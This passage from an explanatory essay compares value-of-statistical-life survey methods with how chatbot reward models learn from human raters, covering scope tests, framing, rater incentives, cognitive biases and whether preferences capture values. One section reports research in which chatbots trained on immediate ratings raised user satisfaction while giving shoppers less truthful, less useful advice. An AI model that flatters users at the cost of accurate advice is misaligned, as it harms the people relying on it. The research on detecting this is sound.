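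$50 ÷ 0.00001 = $5 million

and

$60 ÷ 0.0001 = $600,000.

Under the standard model, payments for such small risks should be nearly proportional to the reduction, so people who offer $50 for the first should offer almost $500 for the second. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, distinguish a weak test, which requires only that payment rise with the reduction, from a strong test, which requires it to be nearly proportional. The answers in the example pass only the weak test. A researcher who asked only the first question would report $5 million without discovering this.

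Real answers often fail too. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of 405 studies in an earlier review passed even the weak test. (The 405 are probably separate estimates, since the OECD counts only 72 studies in the same database.) In the British car survey, people also said what they would pay for a feature that cut the risk by 2 in 100,000 instead of 5. Their answers implied a VSL of £1.21 million for the larger cut and £2.21 million for the smaller one. Almost half the sample gave the same answer to both questions, including 13% who would pay nothing for either. Another 11% offered more for the smaller cut.

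Jones-Lee and his colleagues had the same difficulty in a 1993 study of injuries. Two consecutive questions described the same injury, but one offered a risk reduction three times as large as the other. Of the 395 people who answered the pair, 45% gave the same amount to both questions.

Part of the explanation is that people find small probabilities hard to use. The car survey asked people whether they would rather cut a risk from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000, or from 20 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000. The second choice prevents five times as many deaths, but 47% of people got the question wrong. So stating a risk in a survey doesn't guarantee that people will answer as if they understood it.

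Jones-Lee's team later tried to avoid small probabilities by splitting the question into steps. They asked what people would pay for a quick and certain cure for an injury, and what compensation they would want for suffering it. Then they asked what extra risk of death people would accept from a treatment that might restore them to normal health. If avoiding the injury is worth £2,000 to someone who would accept an extra risk of 1 in 1,000, the simplest version of the calculation gives a VSL of

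£2,000 ÷ 0.001 = £2 million.

The amounts people gave became more sensitive to how bad the injury was, but the method multiplies errors. When the team added another step through a milder injury, the average VSL was more than six times as high. They settled on about £1 million in 1997 prices, close to the £902,500 the government already used. By 2022 the figure for British road projects had risen to around £2 million.

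Herrera-Araujo and colleagues suggest asking about larger risks, measured in percentages, and then correcting for the fact that people pay less per unit when a large payment would use up much of their income. They have tested the correction only on simulated answers.

### Scope tests for raters

Developers can run a scope test by planting errors. They take a good letter to a landlord, make one copy with a wrong date and another with the wrong date and four other errors, and ask raters how many points each copy should lose on a ten-point scale. Raters who take off two points for one error and two for five notice that something is wrong but not how much. A reward model trained on their scores would penalize five errors little more than one.

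It's best to show each copy to a different group of raters. A rater who sees both can easily work out that the second should score lower, and may adjust her answer to look consistent.

Pairwise verdicts allow a similar check, because gaps should add up under the logit rule. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%, each gap is 1, so A should beat C by 2, or 88% of the time. If raters pick A over C only 75% of the time, they may be insensitive to the size of the difference, or they may differ from one another. When half of the raters see a gap of 3 at each step and the other half are indifferent, the pooled results are 73%, 73% and 75%, even though each rater's gaps add up. Developers therefore need repeated verdicts or graded scores from the same people before they conclude that raters are at fault.

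Looking for contradictions is a weaker check because random answers often pass it. In Hammitt and Tunçel's survey, 88% of people ranked three patterns of risk reduction without contradicting themselves, but a rater who picks a winner at random in each of three comparisons would avoid contradiction 75% of the time.

### Different questions, different answers

Survey answers also depend heavily on framing, or how a question presents the choice. In the British car survey, a question about preventing 100 deaths a year implied a VSL of £7.35 million for transport deaths, while one about paying higher local taxes implied £280,000. Hammitt and Tunçel describe a smaller difference in a 2001 survey about a pneumonia vaccine. People said they would pay about 1.6 times as much when the researchers described the benefit as a longer life expectancy instead of a lower yearly risk.

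Developers can test for framing by randomly varying the instructions. Some raters could be asked to choose the better letter, some the letter they would send themselves, and some the letter more likely to get the boiler repaired. If the winning letter depends on the question, averaging the results would hide the disagreement. Developers have to decide which question matches the chatbot's purpose. "Better" is probably the worst of the three because each rater can read it differently.

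### Giving people a reason to answer truthfully

In *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2007) used standard economic theory to predict how people answer surveys. They call a question consequential if the respondent thinks the answer might influence a decision and cares about the result. If either condition fails, every answer leaves the respondent equally well off, so the theory can't predict which one they will give.

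Suppose a town asks residents whether it should build a water project and charge every household $250. A yes makes both the project and the bill more likely, so a resident does best by saying yes only if the project is worth $250 to her. If a charity instead asks whether she would donate to the same project, a resident who wants it has a reason to say yes even if she doesn't plan to donate, because her answer may help get the project started and she can still refuse to pay later. *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions* (Carson and Groves, 2010) argues that researchers wrongly lump these cases together as "hypothetical bias".

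Their cleanest evidence comes from a water supply project in Rhode Island. 48% of people supported it at a price of $250 in a survey that fed into the decision, and 46% did in the binding vote that followed. This is a good result for surveys, but local voters could understand a water bill far more easily than a change in risk of 1 in 100,000. Making a question consequential gives people a reason to answer carefully, but it doesn't help them with numbers they can't interpret.

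Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that consequential questions, follow-up questions about certainty, and "cheap talk" all reduced the bias. Cheap talk is a script warning people that survey answers tend to be too high. Carson and Groves object that the script may lower answers for bad reasons, for example by making people suspect that the product is poor or that their neighbours won't pay. The objection is strong, because a lower answer isn't necessarily more accurate. It would also apply to telling raters that earlier raters were too generous.

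A rater's verdict may well influence the chatbot, but she usually has no reason to care how. She does care about her pay. If the company pays her for agreeing with other raters, she earns the most by picking the response she expects them to pick, even if she personally needs one in plainer English.

Known-answer questions are a better basis for pay. Suppose reading two letters carefully costs a rater 50 cents' worth of time. Careful raters get 95% of the known-answer questions right, and those who guess get 50%. If one comparison in ten has a known answer and she can't tell which, a bonus of b dollars for each correct one makes careful reading worthwhile when

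0.1 × (0.95 − 0.50) × b > $0.50,

so b has to be above about $11. That costs the company about $1.06 per comparison in bonuses.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies this kind of payment. It recommends questions whose answers are nearly certain and whose format matches the rest of the work. In experiments with real incentives, these questions were better at revealing raters' behavior than traditional attention checks, which instruct people to give a particular answer. But the method rewards care on questions with a right answer, and nobody can mark a rater's taste in letters right or wrong.

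Developers can get more truthful reports of taste by giving raters what they choose. A company could ask people to bring letters they need to write and let them keep the draft they prefer. Or it could ask each person to make ten choices between assistants, pick one of those choices at random, and give them the assistant they chose in it for a month. Any of the ten might count, so a person does best by answering each one truthfully. Both methods turn a stated preference into something close to a revealed one, but they cost more than ordinary rating and are unsuitable for dangerous requests.

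### Asking how sure people are

In a certainty follow-up, researchers ask survey respondents who said they would pay how sure they are, and often count an unsure yes as a no. If 50 out of 100 people say yes but only 30 are sure, estimated support falls from 50% to 30%.

Raters can answer the same question, but developers can't copy the correction, because a comparison has no equivalent of "no". They could count an unsure verdict as half a vote for each draft. Suppose 60 raters choose A and 40 choose B, but only 20 of the first group and 30 of the second are sure. Draft A then gets

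20 + (50 ÷ 2) = 45 votes,

and B wins with 55. Before relying on this, developers should check that confident raters give the same verdict when they see the drafts again. Some people are confident about everything, and a rater can be quite sure of a tenancy law that doesn't exist.

### How far surveys agree with behaviour

Researchers can seldom check a person's answer to a safety survey against the same choice in real life, so they usually compare average results. The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* reports an average VSL of $5.1 million from surveys published since 2009 and $5.7 million from market studies. With older studies included, the averages are $6.3 million and $6.4 million.

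The agreement is weaker when the OECD separates the methods.

| Method | Type of evidence | Average VSL |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent valuation | Survey | $4.2 million |
| Choice experiments | Survey | $6.5 million |
| Wages | Market | $8.4 million |
| Consumer purchases | Market | $3.5 million |

These averages don't adjust for income differences between the countries studied. Findings also differ between reviews of single countries. The EPA found in 2016 that American market estimates tend to be higher than survey estimates, while a 2023 review of Canadian studies found survey estimates about twice as high as market estimates.

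Two errors may also be cancelling each other out. Asking about imaginary money pushes survey estimates up. But the typical survey since 2009 asks about a risk reduction of 10 to 15 in 100,000 a year, which is more than the whole risk of dying in an average American job. People who barely respond to the size of a reduction will give a lower VSL when it is large. The OECD's averages are good evidence that surveys don't produce wildly different values overall, but much weaker evidence that any particular survey measured what people want, since surveys that fail scope tests can still give a believable average.

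### What happened after the rating

Reward learning has the same weakness if developers only check whether two groups of raters agree, because both groups may overlook the same drawbacks. A better test is whether ratings predict what happens to the user. *RLHS* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers, using language models to play most of the shoppers. Training on ratings given straight after the advice could raise satisfaction while leaving shoppers worse off. When raters first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature the shopper needed, training produced more truthful and useful advice. Human testers also did better with chatbots trained this way. The method depends on simulating realistic outcomes, which is easier for a purchase than for a dispute with a landlord.

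Real users can misjudge results even after experiencing them. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced software developers on 246 tasks in their own projects and randomly decided when they could use AI tools. The early-2025 tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The result applies to those tools and those developers, but it is still a clear reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of time saved, even when the users have done the work themselves.

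A company could test its letters in a similar way by randomly giving each tenant one of two styles. Suppose 70% of tenants given style A like the letter when they first read it, compared with 60% of those given style B, but two weeks later landlords have repaired 45% of the boilers in the first group and 55% in the second. Because the styles were assigned randomly, helpful landlords are equally common in both groups, apart from chance, so the ratings favour the less effective style. Tenants whose boilers are still broken may be more likely to reply when the company asks about repairs, so it would need to follow up with those who don't reply.

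Developers could immediately start planting errors, varying the instructions and asking raters how certain they are, since all three fit into the rating work they already pay for. They could also start following up with users on tasks that have quick, clear results. About 1,000 replies would be enough to estimate a success rate to within 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to catch large errors in the ratings. Letting raters keep what they choose requires recruiting new raters, so a small group would be most useful as a check on ordinary raters. The results of advice on pensions or careers may take decades to appear, so developers will have to depend on stated preferences there for much longer.

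## Mistaken choices and what should count as a value

People also make choices they regret even when they know the facts, have good options and bear the consequences. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give a standard example. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, people typically wait the extra day. Thirty days later, when the choice is $100 now or $110 tomorrow, some of them take the $100.

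This is present bias. A simple model gives full weight to whatever happens now and a smaller weight, say 0.8, to everything later. Thirty days ahead, the $100 is worth 80 and the $110 is worth 88. Once the $100 is available immediately, it is worth 100, while the $110 is still worth 88.

Present bias lowers the estimated VSL when people pay for safety before they get it. Suppose a driver is planning for next year and would pay $80 then to cut that year's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If she has to pay today, she gives the payment full weight but still gives the protection a weight of 0.8, so she will pay only $64. An economist would infer a VSL of $8 million from the plan and $6.4 million from the purchase.

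Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can distort the estimates more. Suppose losses count double, and a worker would value a 1 in 100,000 reduction in her risk of death at $80 if neither side of the trade felt like a loss. She would give up only $40 in pay for a job that is safer by that amount, because the lost pay counts double. She would ask for $160 to take a job that is more dangerous by the same amount, because the lost safety counts double. Her choices imply a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $4 million when she considers the safer job and $16 million when she considers the more dangerous one.

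Habit is harder to see in the data. A driver who has taken the same road for ten years may no longer compare it with others, but her trips look like those of someone who loves the road. A logit model can represent habit as a bonus for whatever the person chose last time. An analyst who leaves the bonus out will attribute its effect to the road's features. People who have just moved house can help separate habit from preference because they have no local habits yet.

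People also overlook costs they know about. In a 2009 study, Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft added price tags that included sales tax to some goods in a California supermarket. Shoppers paid the tax at the till either way, and most knew it, yet sales of the tagged goods fell by about 8%. If people notice only half of a cost, the fitted weight on money is half what it should be, so the estimated VSL doubles, as it does when surveys use imaginary money.

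### Attention as a cost

Overlooking something can be sensible when checking would take more effort than the answer is worth. Economists call this rational inattention. In their model, a person decides how closely to study the options and pays for information according to how far it moves her choices away from her usual pattern. Let pₐ be how often she picks option a across all the cases she meets, and qₐ how likely she is to pick it in this case. In each case she maximises

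Σ qₐuₐ − κ Σ qₐ log(qₐ ÷ pₐ),

where uₐ is the option's true value to her and κ is the cost of attention. The solution makes qₐ proportional to

pₐ × exp(uₐ ÷ κ).

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived this result in 2015, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) applies it to raters. If the options look alike before the person studies them, the p's are equal and drop out, which leaves the logit rule with κ in place of σ. So people who are saving effort can produce the same choice probabilities as people with hidden reasons. The full formula also matches the one for a chatbot tuned against a reward model, with the person's usual choices in place of the chatbot's outputs before tuning.

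Suppose one letter to the landlord is better than another by 2 points. With κ at 1, a rater picks the better letter 88% of the time, and with κ at 4, only 62%. Her choice also depends on how often she picks the first letter overall. If she does so 80% of the time, that adds log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39, to the log-odds that she picks it here. With κ at 1, she will then pick the first letter 35% of the time even when the second is 2 points better.

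Matějka and McKay's model also avoids the logit rule's mistake about the repainted buses. Commuters who know that both colours of bus offer the same service treat them as one option, so half of them still drive.

Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 method by Hoiles and colleagues that tests whether some combination of a reward function and a cost of attention could explain a person's choices, and estimates both. They add that nobody optimises perfectly, as we can see from chess programs that beat every human, but that researchers have done relatively little to infer rewards from the choices of imperfect optimisers.

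### Differences that raters miss

When raters split evenly between two letters, the letters may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that is hard to spot. Suppose one letter gives the wrong legal deadline, which makes it 4 points worse, but raters so rarely check dates that κ is effectively 20. They pick the correct letter 55% of the time, and a standard reward model learns a gap of 0.2. More verdicts will not correct this, because they depend only on the true gap divided by κ. Xing shows that halving raters' attention also roughly quadruples the minimum number of verdicts needed to find out which letter is better.

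Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, letter A is the best, B is second and C is worst. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, perhaps because B and C have the same layout and their differences stand out. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins

(40% + 88%) ÷ 2 = 64%,

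so the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. The Borda count caused similar reversals among raters who wanted different things, but here they all want the same thing.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. If a single score for each chatbot explained the votes, the measured gaps between chatbots would cancel around any loop, from A to B to C and back to A. The part that did not cancel made up 4.2% of the squared gaps, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). This misfit is small, and the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which can cause the same pattern without uneven attention.

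Developers could learn more by timing raters. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, and its timing gave a little. Response times would be easy to record, but they would miss some mistakes, because a rater who never thinks to check the deadline may choose quickly and confidently.

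### Learning the bias from data

A developer who corrects for the wrong bias can make things worse. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a system that attributes the late nights to present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

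Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn how a person plans, instead of assuming a particular bias. Behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationality, so they assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version of their method, developers also know the person's rewards in some of the tasks. In the other, developers assume that the person plans fairly well.

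A neural network learns to imitate the person's planning by predicting their moves from a map and a reward function. The researchers then infer the reward function on a new map by adjusting it until the network's predictions match the person's moves there.

They tested this on simulated people walking around random 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. The twelve kinds of walker included short-sighted, overconfident and present-biased ones, with and without random noise in their moves. They scored each inferred reward function by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner collects when using it.

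| How the learner modelled the walker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed the logit rule | 79.7% |
| Learned the planning from 7,000 walks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planning and rewards together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planning and rewards together, from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions, but the last row shows how much the learner depends on assuming that people plan fairly well. The network was also an imperfect planner. For walkers who planned perfectly, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. For present-biased walkers without noise, the exact calculation ignored their bias but still scored about 96%, while the same network scored 91% to 92%. The exact calculation scored below 10% for some of the noisy walkers,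 so in these tests an analyst gained more from allowing for noise than from identifying the bias.

### When the bias is known

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how well a learner could do if it knew the person's bias exactly. They found that biased people can be easier to learn from than perfect planners, though they had expected the opposite.

In their driving simulation, a car has to merge into traffic, and the learner starts with four equally likely reward functions, which differ in things like how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the learner still gives the true reward a probability of about 25% after watching her. A driver who plans only three steps ahead swings off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and merges otherwise. Watching her raises the probability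 of the true reward to about 50% (a geometric average).

In small random tasks, seven of the eight kinds of bias had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect planning did. The exception was a bias based on loss aversion. Many other settings of these biases made the reward harder to infer. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

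The benefit disappears if the learner assumes the wrong bias. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she never considers a bigger one further away. A learner that applies the logit rule with full foresight infers that she doesn't want the bigger one. In Chan and colleagues' tests, such mistakes could make the learner's inferences worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. But getting the bias roughly right was often enough. A learner that modelled the person as short-sighted, but with the wrong formula, still did much better than one that assumed the logit rule.

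Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the assumed model of a person can, in the worst case, cause a very large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but still causes such an error. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the data, so real people are unlikely to match it.

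Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the human model,

where the error in the model measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The condition is roughly that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises never becomes more attractive again later. The number c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward.

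Hong and colleagues checked this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and treated it as the true human model. As they mixed more of this model into the learner's assumptions, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate.

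The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Only the pad's position was unknown, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the right answer, which nobody has in practice. They also assumed that the data identify the reward. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in the reward can still do great harm in a new environment.

### Models closer to how people decide

Some recent work builds particular mental shortcuts into the choice model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. She is more likely to attend to an object if ignoring it would lead to a bad plan, but attending to each object takes effort, and she may have habits of attention. For example, a driver from southern California may have learned to ignore ice.

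In their simulation, a driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, and slips sideways 40% of the time on ice. A driver who ignores ice takes a risk without knowing it. Standard IRL would attribute her route to a weaker dislike of crashes. Banerjee and colleagues instead fit the habits of attention that make her route most probable.

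They simulated 1,000 drivers with 125 trips each, and their estimates were most accurate for the habits that mattered least. A tendency to ignore parked cars was much harder to detect than a tendency to ignore cones, because the penalty for a crash is so large that drivers usually attended to the cars anyway. This is a problem for safety, since a habit of ignoring something dangerous may go undetected until a trip when it matters. Their tests on real traffic scenes also used simulated drivers.

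*Cumulative prospect theory*, an economic model of risky choice, accounts for loss aversion and for people's tendency to give rare events too much weight. Suppose a pedestrian treats a 1% chance of colliding with a robot as if it were 5%. A learner that assumes she weighs the odds correctly will infer that a collision is five times as bad for her as it is. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) compares this kind of learner with one that uses cumulative prospect theory in a simulated navigation task. When the simulated person weighed risks in this distorted way, the second learner recovered a better reward function. The researchers have not yet tested the method on people.

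In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) study how people decide which of two patients should get a kidney. In their two-stage model, a person first simplifies each fact about the patients, for instance by recording only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. The person then combines the simplified facts, perhaps by counting how many favour each patient. Models of this kind predicted people's kidney decisions at least as well as earlier models did, and they also showed which rules people used.

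Choices don't show whether a rule is a mistake. Someone who treats having one dependent the same as having four may be saving effort, or may believe that a parent of one child deserves the same chance as a parent of four. Cousins and colleagues can detect the rule in either case, but a hospital that wants to follow people's values needs to know the reason for it.

### When a person's choices conflict

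In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is good for people without deciding which of their choices are mistakes. They separate the options from the frame, which is anything about the situation that affects the choice but not what the options are worth, such as the order of a list or the date of the question. Option x counts as better than y for a person only if she never picks y when x is available, whatever the frame. If she picks x in one frame and y in another, the economist doesn't rank them. The economist may also discard a choice given good evidence that she misunderstood the options.

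An older approach, taken by the economist John Harsanyi, is to count the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was calm. Many behavioural economists have followed him by trying to work out what people would choose without their biases.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychology. They argue that psychologists have no evidence of such a chooser. Without their errors of attention, memory and self-control, people may still have no consistent set of preferences.

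The driver with present bias shows how much the approaches differ. She will pay $64 today for a reduction in next year's risk, but would commit $80 of next year's money to the same reduction. Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that would charge her $70 today for that reduction.

| Approach | What the safety is worth to her | The $70 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases as they stand | $64 | Reject |
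| Bernheim and Rangel | Between $64 and $80 | No verdict |
| Well-informed choice, with present bias as a mistake | $80 | Accept |
| Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden | No true figure behind the two choices | Her "true preference" can't settle it |

Bernheim and Rangel's approach makes the conflict explicit, but it often gives a regulator little guidance. For the loss-averse worker, it gives a VSL range of $4 million to $16 million, which includes the central values that the main American agencies use.

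The objection to an inner chooser is strongest in cases like the driver's. She knows every relevant fact on both occasions, and no further information would tell her how much today should count. An economist who calls the $64 a mistake is judging how people ought to treat the future. The objection is weaker for slips. A shopper who forgets the sales tax may put the goods back when a sign reminds her, and be glad of the reminder. It is then reasonable to call her first choice a mistake. Her own correction is better evidence than a theory of what she would want if she were rational.

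Sugden has argued elsewhere that economists should aim to give people opportunities and let them choose. A shop can do this by selling the safety device for $70, but a regulator setting an air quality standard cannot.

Some work on reward learning also assumes an inner chooser. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) assumes that raters have true preferences that bias can obscure. Its method estimates how rational a rater is likely to be in each comparison and gives less weight to verdicts that look biased. This makes sense when a confident tone has misled a rater. But if the method gives less weight to her preference for a letter that gets her $100 now over one that may get her $110 later, the developers are deciding how patient she should be.

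### Governing on people's behalf

Grüne-Yanoff asks when a government that uses the VSL is acting on its citizens' behalf. The usual justification for using it is that the government then reduces a risk only if the people who benefit value the reduction enough to bear its cost. He argues that this justification requires the government to measure their preferences accurately, allow for differences between situations, combine conflicting preferences in a way citizens have agreed to, and use the preferences that are relevant to the risk. He concludes that the VSL from wage studies, as agencies use it, meets none of these requirements.

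Agencies routinely take a value estimated from the risk of one kind of death and apply it to another. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration justified trans fat labels using a value of a statistical life (VSL) from the labour market, although trans fats cause disease over decades and most of the deaths in wage studies are sudden accidents. The EPA used wages to value clean drinking water when it could have looked at what people pay for bottled water. People may fear a slow illness more or less than an accident, and a single VSL cannot reflect this.

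Averaging can also override a majority. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents would each pay $20 for a safety measure and the other 40 would each pay $100. The average is $52, so a measure that costs $40 each passes a cost-benefit test, although 60% of the residents would vote against it. Grüne-Yanoff therefore argues that an average is not just a more precise kind of vote. He would also give more weight to people who are more exposed to a risk, such as motorcyclists, who care whether crash barriers have sharp edges when most drivers don't.

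Irrational choices worry Grüne-Yanoff less. A son who follows his father into the mines may ignore his own fear of accidents out of loyalty, and a government acting on the son's behalf should respect that. Grüne-Yanoff also argues that people cope well enough with familiar risks because their survival has always depended on it. This seems too optimistic about people's judgment, since until recently they had no need to tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 5 in 100,000, and surveys show that many find it hard. But he would not use the value of a statistical life (VSL) where people's preferences are unstable or poorly considered.

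He would still use the VSL, but with separate values for different kinds of risk, and with surveys where no similar market exists. His argument about transfer is the strongest because agencies could act on it now. His argument about majorities applies to any policy whose benefits people value differently, and a majority vote does not reflect how much the minority cares.

### Are preferences too thin a target for AI?

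Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a broader case against preferences in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), where they criticise what they call the preferentist approach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach rests on three assumptions: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data makes them safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI system to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects agree on those standards.

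Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values and that 79% never define or describe values. But they found the papers by following citations to four well-known works, at least three of them on learning from human feedback, so their sample probably overstates how much the whole field relies on preferences.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who puts a career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. A preference ranking also omits the person's reasons, so a developer can't tell how it should apply to a new case. Edelman and colleagues accept that economists can correct preferences for addiction or missing information, but someone has to decide what counts as addiction or as enough information,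 and the preferences don't determine that.

A tenant who asks a chatbot for a letter threatening her landlord may want to be taken seriously, or she may just be furious tonight. A system that recorded the first reason could suggest a firm letter that would work better than a threat, while one that recorded only her choice would learn that she likes threats. Edelman and colleagues want models of value that keep such reasons, but they concede that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

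Reasons have weaknesses as evidence too. A tenant's explanation of her choice is another answer without consequences, and people can invent a respectable reason after they choose. A developer who infers her reason instead may get it wrong.

The main argument for relying on preferences is that this limits what others can do to people in the name of their own good. If a company may set aside a request because it conflicts with the user's deeper values, the company decides what those values are, and it may have commercial reasons to favour some over others. Such corrections threaten what Thomas Schelling, quoted by Grüne-Yanoff, called the "inalienable right to make one's own mistakes". Although a preference is a crude guide to what a user values, the user can tell when someone has overruled it.

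This defence works much better for a direct request than for behaviour. A user who scrolls through videos until three in the morning has not asked anyone to keep her awake, and an app that infers she prefers scrolling and shows her more videos is not protecting her freedom. The defence also doesn't cover requests that would harm other people.

Some companies write down the values they want a model to follow instead of inferring them all from preferences. Edelman and colleagues cite as an example OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. They object that such documents state values without an account of what a value is, and they expect vague principles to need constant revision as new cases come up.

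Developers can use evidence about people's deeper values without overruling their choices. They can treat a suspected mistake as a reason to inform the user or ask a question, and leave the decision to her when she is the one who bears the consequences. The chatbot would warn the angry tenant that threats could weaken her case and offer a firm draft without them. If she still wants to send an angry letter, it would help her write one that stays within the law.
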